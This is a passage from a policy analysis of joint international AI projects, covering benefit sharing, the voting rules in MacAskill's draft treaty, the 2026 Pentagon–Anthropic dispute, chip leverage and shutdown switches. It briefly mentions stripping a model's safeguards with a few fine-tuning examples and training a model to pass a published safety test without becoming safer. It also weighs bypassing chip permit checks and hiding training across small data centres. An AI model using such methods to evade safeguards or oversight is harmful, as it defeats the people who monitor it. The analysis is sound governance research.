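The seven countries have also promised that the work will rest on open science. This avoids many arguments about who may use the results, as it did for the genome. But American and Chinese companies will also be able to use whatever EFAI publishes, just as Celera used the public sequence, and they have far more computing power to exploit it. EFAI could publish only research papers or also release model weights. Releasing weights would help European start-ups more, but EFAI could not recall them if a model turned out to be dangerous.

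The countries want to run the project through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which still needs the Commission's approval. The EU created this type of body in 2022 so that groups of at least three member states could run digital projects together without negotiating a new treaty. The first EDICs, including one for language technology, date from 2024. An assembly of members takes the main decisions and appoints a director to run the organisation. Companies may join, but the member states must keep a majority of the votes however much money the companies contribute.

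That rule could matter a great deal because private partners have pledged most of the announced cash. If the EDIC runs the laboratory, governments will control the laboratory. If the EDIC only manages the public computing time and a separate non-profit employs the researchers, the private founders could have much more influence. AMD's position would need particular care, since it could gain from selling chips to the countries that supply EFAI's computing power. Similarly, the genome project bought sequencing machines from Applied Biosystems, whose parent company was also financing Celera.

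EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers can improve the research, but the division of power depends on the EDIC's statutes.

EFAI would fit awkwardly with Intelsat for AGI. Germany and the Netherlands belong to EFAI and are also among MacAskill's nine founders, so they would have to promise to keep EFAI away from frontier training or persuade the other founders to make an exception. France and Italy are not among the nine, so like every outsider in MacAskill's proposal, they would have to stop frontier training or lose their AI trade. EFAI is a modest start on the "Airbus for AGI" that MacAskill imagined as a bargaining threat, but its founders present it as a way to keep talent in Europe and have not asked it to press Washington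 for a share in an American project.

### Alliances that coordinate

The United States has organised its allies around the supply of chips. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica with a declaration on securing everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. The first signatories included Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which along with the United States are five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders. Pax Silica does not train models, and its declaration does not bind members to a joint budget.

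US efforts to expand Pax Silica have met resistance in Europe. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, attended the first meeting but did not sign at the time. European governments have reason to be cautious, since a US-led alliance could draw their companies further into American restrictions on trade with China. EFAI's founders, by contrast, list technological sovereignty among their aims. A coalition like the one MacAskill proposes would need European governments to accept a much greater American role than the one in Pax Silica.

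China has proposed its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, where China wants to put the headquarters. The organisation is meant to coordinate rules for AI and help developing countries use the technology, which appeals to governments outside Pax Silica and the Five Eyes. China's frontier models come from its own companies, and the proposal does not involve building one jointly.

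The organisation also makes MacAskill's hopes for China harder to realise. He would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, but China would still join on worse terms than the nine founders. It would not have that disadvantage in its own organisation.

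## How could a joint AI project share its benefits?

Any joint AI project has to decide early how it will share its benefits, because governments will ask what they are getting before they pay. The four earlier ventures each used a different rule. Intelsat paid its investors a return, ITER gives every member all the research results, the genome project gave its product to everyone, and ICANN spends its fees on the service it runs. For AI, the seven countries behind EFAI have promised open science, while MacAskill proposes giving outsiders cheap access to models and a small share of the profits.

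| Rule | What an AI project would share | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Returns by investment (Intelsat) | Profits, and low prices for members that use the models heavily | Rich members |
| Full knowledge for part of the cost (ITER) | Training methods and research results, with contracts and jobs at home | Members that already have chips and engineers |
| Immediate release (genome) | The model weights, or the research behind them | Anyone with enough computing power, member or not |
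| Fees spent on a common service (ICANN) | Safety testing, accident reports and shared data | All users, a little each |

ICANN's rule is the easiest to copy. If a project sold $300 billion of AI services a year, a 1 per cent charge would bring in $3 billion, about twenty times ICANN's income. The money could pay for testing laboratories, or for training data in languages that companies neglect. But customers in poor countries would pay the charge too, and an organisation funded by fees may be slow to spend them on others, as ICANN was with its auction proceeds.

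### What a share of the profits would be worth

MacAskill's plan is closest to Intelsat's rule. The draft treaty that Forethought published gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Later members and companies can buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population.

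The example below rests on four assumptions:

- The project makes a profit of $100 billion a year and pays all of it out.
- 190 countries are in good standing, with 8 billion people between them.
- The founders also draw on the reserved 10 per cent, which the draft leaves unclear.
- The three countries' populations are rounded.

The reserved share is then $10 billion a year. Half is split equally among 190 countries, giving each $26.3 million, and the other half is split by population, giving each country 62.5 cents per inhabitant.

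| | Population | Equal half | Population half | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga | 100,000 | $26.3m | $0.1m | $26.4m | $264 |
| Ghana | 35 million | $26.3m | $21.9m | $48.2m | $1.38 |
| India | 1.45 billion | $26.3m | $906.3m | $932.6m | $0.64 |

This would be a useful sum for Tonga, but India's share per person would equal about five hours' income for someone living on $3 a day. To pay every Indian $100 a year, the project would need a profit of about $15.5 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output. Leaving the founders out of the reserved share would raise the other countries' payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

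The formula also pays the most per person to the countries least able to threaten the project. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they won't steal the weights or race the project. Tonga wouldn't do either, but China could do both, and it would receive about $0.9 billion a year for giving up its own frontier models. Paying out the whole 10 per cent by population would nearly double China's share and cut Tonga's to $125,000, but $1.8 billion would still be poor compensation for giving up an industry that China considers strategic. A rival's main reasons to stay in good standing would therefore have to be trade and access to the models, rather than the money.

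The reserved share would cost the investors little. If they put in $1 trillion and the countries in good standing paid nothing, a $100 billion profit would give the investors a return of 9 per cent instead of 10. MacAskill could propose a larger share, though each extra percentage point would make the plan harder for Washington to accept. He also promises "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", without saying what these are or who would decide what is fair.

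A joint project may have no profit to share for years if it keeps spending its revenue on larger training runs. Promises to share can also weaken once the money arrives. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes the Windfall Clause, a proposal that companies commit now to giving away part of any enormous future profits. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave the excess to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. A treaty is harder to abandon than a company's structure, but governments break financial promises too. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

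### Access that someone else can switch off

Cheap access to the models could be worth much more to a country than its dividend. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries in early 2025. A joint project could charge less in poorer countries, as cloud companies and streaming services do, although some customers in richer countries would disguise their location to get the lower price. Intelsat's history suggests that the public may also see little of the discount if a state telephone company buys the access and resells it.

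Whoever runs the model can also shut it off. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models*, 2026). The company called the order disproportionate and switched both models off worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). The order made no exception for allies. The countries affected included Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026), all founders in MacAskill's plan. Two weeks later Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US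 eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

MacAskill's treaty guards against this by requiring two-thirds of the votes to remove a country's good standing, so the United States could not do it alone. But in June American officials needed no vote, because the company and its staff were within their reach. Half of the joint project's computing power would also be on American soil.

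Dennis and colleagues worry about a slower version of the same problem, in which a country builds its public services on a foreign model and then has to accept unrelated demands to keep it. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 governments by the European think tank ECFR, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service. Such a clause would be most useful if the data centre were outside the country most likely to break it. Sastry and colleagues consider licensing trusted bodies to hold the model themselves. A copy in Berlin would keep working whatever the US government decided, but every extra copy would also have to be guarded.

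### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing the weights would make access permanent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that this is one of the few ways poorer countries can gain any control over the AI they use. It cites a finding that only 39 countries host large public cloud centres, and only 30 of those have centres with the chips AI needs. A country with none can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Gomes thinks restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised suppliers.

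The same permanence makes publishing a model's weights dangerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. After release, the developer can't see how people use the model, and fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

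Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's paid service, and he concludes that closed models have the same weakness. They do, but OpenAI can block an account or stop customers from retraining its models, whereas no developer can stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded to their own computers.

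Tse and colleagues point out that running and altering the largest models takes expensive equipment and skilled people. That would stop most lone criminals but not a hostile government, which a coalition of democracies would probably worry about most.

A model's capability therefore matters more than whether openness is good in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without that condition, which a joint project to build the world's most capable models would be unlikely to meet.

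As a compromise, Sastry and colleagues suggest publishing a model's weights once better models have overtaken it and the risks look low. Both conditions are needed, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better one appears, although defenders may by then have stronger tools. Delay also has drawbacks, since Williams found that even about two years of restrictions on Celera's genes reduced later research on them. In MacAskill's plan, releasing weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a release alone, and the countries that most wanted the weights might have no vote.

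### Shared methods and home-country contracts

ITER's members each receive everything the project learns. For AI, this would mean sharing how the developers prepared the data, designed the network and scored the model's answers during training. Dennis and colleagues observe that this knowledge has limited value to anyone without chips, good data and skilled staff. It would help Japan or Germany much more than Ghana, so the members that gained most would also be best placed to build a rival. This is acceptable in ITER because its members always intended to build their own fusion plants. A project that depends on staying ahead could instead share the results of its research on health or energy with members and keep its development methods secret.

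Governments will also want contracts and jobs at home. ITER's faulty vacuum vessel shows the danger of dividing one machine among several national suppliers, because a mistake in one country holds up installation of the others' parts. Splitting the training of a frontier model between countries would carry a similar risk, since thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Running the finished model is much easier to divide. Each copy works independently, so a data centre in Canada can serve customers while one in Korea is still under construction.

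MacAskill would put half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Training the models in one place and serving customers from the rest would be efficient. If the training took place in the United States, the partners would get data centers and jobs, and the US government would have jurisdiction over the training. Training in a partner country would be fairer to the others but probably harder for Congress to accept.

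Dennis and colleagues think that countries outside the founding group could more realistically build and manage data centres, or package and assemble chips, than make advanced chips from scratch. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if countries pool their computing power to train a model whose weights stay closed, the arrangement has "redistributed effort without redistributing power". That warning will apply to EFAI unless it releases its models' weights.

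### Does access help poorer countries?

The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. They say that people must benefit materially, and that the opportunity to benefit is not enough. A project that sold everyone the same subscription would fail this test if many people could not use it.

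Many people still lack the means to benefit from AI. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of people on the continent use the internet and that it has under 1 per cent of the world's data centres. *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026) finds that AI has not yet brought poorer countries the productivity gains it has promised in Western, technological settings, and lists electricity, broadband and locally relevant data among the gaps. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), one person who works on open AI said that open access had to come with "the local capacity to actually use it". The interviewees gave quite specific examples of success, such as MapBiomas, which publishes AI tools for mapping biodiversity in its region.

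Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that special sharing schemes will be unnecessary. AI prices keep falling, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open Llama models, and most users will never need to train their own model. Mobile phones also reached poor countries largely through ordinary business, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that they improved incomes, education and public health there. But phones were useful only where there were masts, and about two billion people still have no internet access.

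A joint project that wanted to help the poorest might do better to spend its reserved profits on power lines and broadband than to divide them among 190 governments. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for digital infrastructure now, because it is useful with or without advanced AI and carries few security risks. Dividing the whole $10 billion in the example among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would give each of them $12.50, ten times what they would get if everyone received an equal share. The countries with the most bargaining power would object that they were getting nothing.

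*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single scheme for sharing financial gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous abilities. After a workshop on the same subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended shared datasets, computing credits and patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on agreed terms. Patent pools have widened access to medicines, but they would do less for frontier AI, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights secret.

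### What a project could publish at once

Some of a joint project's work would be worth more to its members if their rivals had it too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Safety findings in AI are similar. They include tests for dangerous abilities, records of accidents, and methods that stop a model from deceiving the people who check it. Celera used the public genome data to gain ground on the laboratories that had produced them, but if a competitor used the project's safety methods, its models would be less likely to harm the project's members. The project could therefore adopt something like the Bermuda rule and publish this work within days.

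The main objection is that safety research and ordinary progress are hard to separate. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, grew partly out of safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Publishing exactly how testers got a model to explain a weapon would also show others how to do the same, and a developer could train a model to pass a published test without making the model safer.

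*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) deals with this problem for the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and America. It sorts their information into what they should obviously share with similar institutes abroad, a grey area, and what they would probably not benefit from sharing. Even the first group would go only to partner institutes, a far more cautious approach than the genome project's use of open databases. Information that companies supplied in confidence is especially hard to share, because the institutes depend on those companies for access to models.

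A joint project would own its models and could require publication in its contract with the developer. It could publish accident reports and general test results by default, withhold newly found weaknesses until engineers had fixed them, and keep weapons-related details secret indefinitely. The developer should not decide which findings to publish, delay or keep secret, since it would have a commercial reason to call a useful safety method a trade secret.

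## Could a joint AI project stop its strongest member or its contractor from taking control?

A developer that chooses which safety findings to publish probably has more influence than the project's members intended. The larger danger is that the developer, or the strongest government behind it, ends up making the decisions the members meant to share.

Each of the four earlier ventures had some protection against a takeover by its strongest member or contractor. Intelsat's interim treaty reserved important decisions for votes that COMSAT could not win alone, and promised a new treaty later. But new members diluted Europe's veto, and the renegotiation succeeded only because Washington agreed to it. Long after COMSAT had lost its majority, Congress pushed Intelsat into private ownership, and the members' votes could not stop it.

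ICANN's participants can remove its board and enforce its bylaws in court. They have never removed the board, and they had no veto over the proposed sale of .org, so the strongest legal pressure came from California's attorney general. ITER's six smaller members hold about 9 per cent each, and the biggest decisions need unanimity, so nobody can take the project over, but for much the same reason a member can't be made to pay on time. The genome laboratories published everything, which left nothing to seize, but a joint AI project can't do that if it wants to keep its weights secret.

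MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI relies mostly on Intelsat's method of reserving some decisions and renegotiating later. Whether it would restrain the United States depends heavily on how the project counts votes.

### The voting rule in numbers

The draft treaty that Forethought published allocates votes by equity, with 52 per cent for the United States, 15 for the other eight founders together, 10 for countries in good standing and up to 23 for later buyers.

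Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the developer, setting the models' rules, deploying a model, removing a country's good standing, and enforcing or amending the treaty.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. But companies can buy some of the 23 per cent, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions alone. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States would also have 67.5 per cent of the votes on the first day, before any of those shares had been sold.

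The draft also does not specify whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes, so the table shows the American position under each reading.

| Who holds the 23% on sale | Does the reserved 10% vote? | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 of 100 (52.0%) | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 52 of 90 (57.8%) | 8 |
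| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 52 of 77 (67.5%) | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 52 of 67 (77.6%) | None |

To stop the United States from acting alone, other countries have to buy just over 1 of the 23 points if the reserved shares carry votes, and more than 11 if they do not.

Until then, Washington could choose the developer, write the model's rules, strip a country of its good standing and amend the treaty, including the two-thirds rule. Even if every country voted, Washington could pass a major decision against all eight other founders with the support of non-founders holding 14.7 of their combined 33 percentage points.

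The main text of MacAskill's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits this requirement, perhaps by oversight. Under it, the United States would need five partners, regardless of who had bought the shares. Its four intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not be enough, so it would also need Germany, Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea. The last four could block any major decision if they voted together.

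The founders' rule would help the smallest members most. If the eight partners divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent, less than the 1 per cent a country needs for a seat on the board. It would still count as one founder in nine.

A single amendment adding the founders' rule to the treaty would therefore close the gap. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so the rule would also apply to any attempt to remove it. The drafters could instead require two-thirds of all 100 points, including any that carry no votes, but that could paralyse the project at the start. If the reserved shares did not vote, the founders would have 67 points between them and need 66.7, so almost any founder could block a major decision.

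The amendment would leave the United States with a veto, because the other members together can have at most 48 points. Since enforcement is a major decision, the other members could never act against the United States for breaking the treaty. They could fix this by barring a member from voting on its own case, though the United States would probably refuse to accept such a clause.

The United States would also keep control of everything not on the list of major decisions, such as budgets, hiring and the size of training runs. The list covers deploying a model, but it is unclear whether that includes using one inside the project. If a model could do AI research, its use inside the project might matter more than anything the project sold.

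Renegotiating later also offers weaker protection than it did in Intelsat, where both sides expected the American lead to shrink. By the time the founding countries in MacAskill's proposal negotiated a permanent treaty, the country with the most computing power might need its partners much less.

### Who holds the machines, the staff and the weights

Votes matter only if the people running the project obey them. If the eight partners split their half of the computing power equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent for the United States.

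Suppose the partners outvoted Washington on a major decision and Washington responded by taking over the data centres on its territory. It could keep training at roughly half the previous speed. The partners would have just as much computing power, but it would be spread across eight countries, and training across such distant machines works badly. Most of the engineers would probably also be in the United States, working for an American company. American officials can order such a company to cut off foreign users without asking any ally, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed.

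Washington could also influence who worked on the project. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support classified American work. If the project adopted similar rules, Washington, as host, could delay or refuse entry to its partners' engineers, leaving the partner governments dependent on reports from Americans.

Intelsat's members were less exposed to the risk of the strongest member taking control. Foreign governments controlled the ground stations in their own countries, so the United States could not have run a global telephone service by itself. However, a country with an AI model's weights and enough data centres can run the model entirely within its borders.

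The partners would still control important supplies, including the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. But installed chips keep working for years, so withholding supplies would do little to stop a sudden takeover. It would do more to deter a government that expected to need several more generations of chips.

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) proposes kill switches that would let the other founders shut down the United States' data centres, but concedes that the country might refuse them.

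### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over military uses of AI showed how a host government can put pressure on a developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote existing law.

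*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The Act lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, noted that using it would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

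Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning one of his under-secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about new contract wording and said they were "very close".

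Two courts reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a proper hearing before acting.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter under this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The judges' main evidence,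 according to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the department kept buying from it.

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant to cover a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

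The department had a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeal, objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The appeals court's majority said that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Michael said Anthropic had also proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its two restrictions. Lin gave these concerns less weight, partly because Anthropic had told the department before the designation that it did not object to the operation.

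Governments that build AI together could face the same dispute among themselves. If the members of a joint project voted to train its models to refuse certain military tasks, their good intentions would not, under the appeals court's reading, prevent the United States from treating the models as a supply-chain risk. An American commander would also have more reason to object to waiting for approval from six of nine governments than from one company.

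A joint project with a monopoly would make the conflict harder to escape. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so he could drop Claude and buy from someone else. If the joint project were the only frontier developer, the United States would have no comparable supplier and a stronger reason to force the project to cooperate.

The dispute also shows that a written limit can do little once a model has been delivered. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's queries to the national security version of Claude, change that version or shut it down. The ban on autonomous warfare therefore depended on the department keeping to the contract. Members of a joint project could run military work only in data centres they jointly controlled, but armed forces would be reluctant to depend on foreign machines during a war.

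Courts would give the partners limited help. Hegseth's designation took effect at once, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend it while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's final ruling came nearly six months after the designation. She relied partly on Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process, rights that foreign governments could not count on in an American court.

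### What the contractor knows

COMSAT could both recommend Intelsat's contracts and cast the largest vote on them. MacAskill's plan separates these roles by not letting companies vote. The project owns the models, and the rights can go to a private developer only through a major decision.

The developer would still know much more than the governments that hired it, and the gap would probably be wider than it was at Intelsat. A telephone administration could measure how many calls a satellite carried and how clear they were, but governments cannot as easily check whether a model will behave in a crisis as it did in testing. At the Anthropic hearing in May, appeals judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

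The Pentagon seems to have misunderstood a product it had used for well over a year. In March, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that the company had secret access, and nobody disputed that a delivered model stays the same until the customer replaces it.

A developer keeps its influence because its customers need new models to replace old ones. Anthropic trains each new version, and the appeals court pointed out that the department could not go on using models "trapped in amber". A joint project would depend on its developer in the same way, but on a much larger scale, because its members would have given up building frontier models elsewhere.

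MacAskill wants the members to set rules that stop the models from being loyal to any one country or person. The members could vote on the wording, but the developer would have to turn it into training examples and scores. A developer that wanted to favour itself, or that gave in to pressure from its home government, could introduce a bias that the members' tests might miss.

Partners could reduce the risk of a takeover by testing each version of the AI themselves. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. Partners could also place their own engineers in the developer's offices. ITER's treaty provided for similar teams in the members' territories, but the members never set them up. The joint project's treaty should therefore require the teams to be in place before training starts.

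Replacing the developer would be difficult because that is also a major decision, which the United States could block. An American company would therefore need only Washington's support to keep the contract. The treaty could make the contract expire every two or three years unless two-thirds of the votes and six founders agreed to renew it. The partners would then have real influence over the developer, though any four of them could threaten to block renewal and leave the project without a developer.

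A second developer able to take over the work would make that threat less dangerous and give the members another expert opinion. MacAskill's plan allows for more than one company. But two developers would compete for the same scarce engineers and chips, and more people would have access to the project's secrets.

### Is partial control better than none?

MacAskill's case for allies taking a minority role is strongest if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, because they would then have no say. He thinks a joint project would help mainly by slowing a dangerous race and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Neither requires partners to have equal votes. A veto over whom the models are loyal to could matter more than votes on budgets, and the United States might accept it because it would still control most other decisions. Partners would also have people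 inside the project who could warn their governments if something went wrong.

The objection is that the allies would give up a lot for this influence. They would contribute money, stop their own frontier training and lend the project legitimacy. MacAskill also expects them to secure the American supply of chips, and gives this as one of the main reasons for the United States to join. If they promised that supply permanently and Washington later ignored a vote, they might have less bargaining power than if they had stayed out.

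The allies would have less reason to accept that risk if the alternative were several regulated companies competing, because the allies could then keep the option of building their own models. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks AI may speed up its own improvement less than he had assumed, and that ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI follow people's intentions.

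A minority role therefore makes most sense for the allies if a single American project is coming anyway. They should insist on the founders' rule and keep some bargaining power after they sign. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could agree to supply chips and equipment one year at a time, and renew only if the United States had respected the previous year's votes. Washington would want longer guarantees before it spent a trillion dollars on data centres, so the length of the supply contracts could matter as much as the division of votes.

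## Could it stop a member from leaving with the technology?

Short-term supply contracts would give the partners something to withhold if Washington ignored a vote. Members of the four earlier ventures also stayed mainly because they would have lost something by leaving that only the other members could provide, and formal penalties played a small part.

| Venture | What a member would lose by leaving | Formal penalty | What weakened the hold |
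|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | American launches for a competing satellite | None | Europe's own rocket, from 1979 |
| ICANN | Names that work for users everywhere | None | Nothing so far |
| ITER | The reactor, including parts it had already delivered | Its full share of the construction cost | Members can stay and pay late |
| Genome project | Grants, and a place in the project | Loss of funding | Celera had its own money |

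ITER comes closest to penalizing a member for leaving, but its treaty gives the other members no way to make that member pay. The better deterrent is that the magnets and steel the member contributed are already in a reactor in France.

The American hold over Intelsat's members lasted until Ariane flew, eleven years after NASA set its conditions for launching Symphonie. Intelsat itself had ordered an Ariane launch in 1977, according to Satellite Today (2026).

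ICANN has been better at keeping countries in its system, because a country with its own version of the root can reach few people through it. A joint AI project would lack this advantage, since a model works just as well for a country that uses it alone. The project would have to keep its members by supplying things they continue to need, such as chips and better models.

### Chips in place of rockets

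Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to American rockets. Their production depends on ASML's printing machines, TSMC's factories, German optics, fast memory from South Korea, and Japanese chemicals and equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

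A country that left would keep the chips it already had, but it would fall behind as the project bought more. Josh You describes one company's growth in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the project's computing power also grew fourfold a year and the departing country's stayed the same, that country would have half as much as a member that had started level with it and stayed after six months, and a quarter as much after a year.

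A member that left with the technology but less computing power would lose proportionally less research speed than computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers and a quarter of the computing power, the leaver would progress at 0.25^0.45, or about 54 per cent, of the project's speed. With a tenth of the computing power, it would progress at about 35 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that withholding chips would slow a determined country without stopping it.

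The threat would work best against members such as Canada or New Zealand, which make none of these chips, and less well against the United States. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. American companies also design most AI chips and supply tools that foreign factories need, so Washington could retaliate. Taiwan would not be a founder, so the treaty would not oblige TSMC to stop supplying American data centres if the other founders asked.

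China's experience suggests how long the leverage could last. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, which had not yet made a working chip. The official target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. That would be nine to eleven years after the Dutch decision, about as long as Europe took to replace American rockets. AI may shorten such projects by helping with the engineering.

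### Data centres abroad and shutdown switches

MacAskill proposes three safeguards to stop the United States from taking the technology for itself: data centres in several countries, shutdown switches that all the founders can access, and divided control of the weights. The draft treaty that Forethought published with his proposal includes only the first.

Spreading out the data centres needs no new invention, but it slows training. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by letting each site train alone for a while and combining the results occasionally. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights this way on machines in several countries, but that model is tiny by frontier standards.

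Better methods of distributed training would help the partners keep the machines apart, but they would also help a country cheat. It could split a secret training run among many small data centres, none large enough to attract attention. Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would weaken his proposal.

The simpler kind of shutdown switch sends the data centre a command to stop, which the host government could block by cutting a cable. In the better version, the chips run only while they keep receiving electronic permits from the founders, so cutting the cable would stop them once the last permit ran out.

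The second version works only if members can't bypass the part of the chip that checks the permits. A government with thousands of chips could study some in a laboratory, look for a way around the check and then modify the rest. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its products had no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. Belfield would add controls to the chips only after governments had set up a chip register and random audits.

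The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use the switch. MacAskill says that leaders of all the founding members would have access to it, which could mean that any one of them could stop the project. Suppose each of the nine had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of doing so without good reason. The chance that at least one would in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. If the rule required two members, the chance of two such decisions in a year would be 7 per cent, and if it required three, the chance of three would be less than 1 per cent. Three members should readily agree to use the switch if Washington had really seized the project, and Washington would find a three-member rule easier to accept than a one-member rule.

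### Dividing the key to the weights

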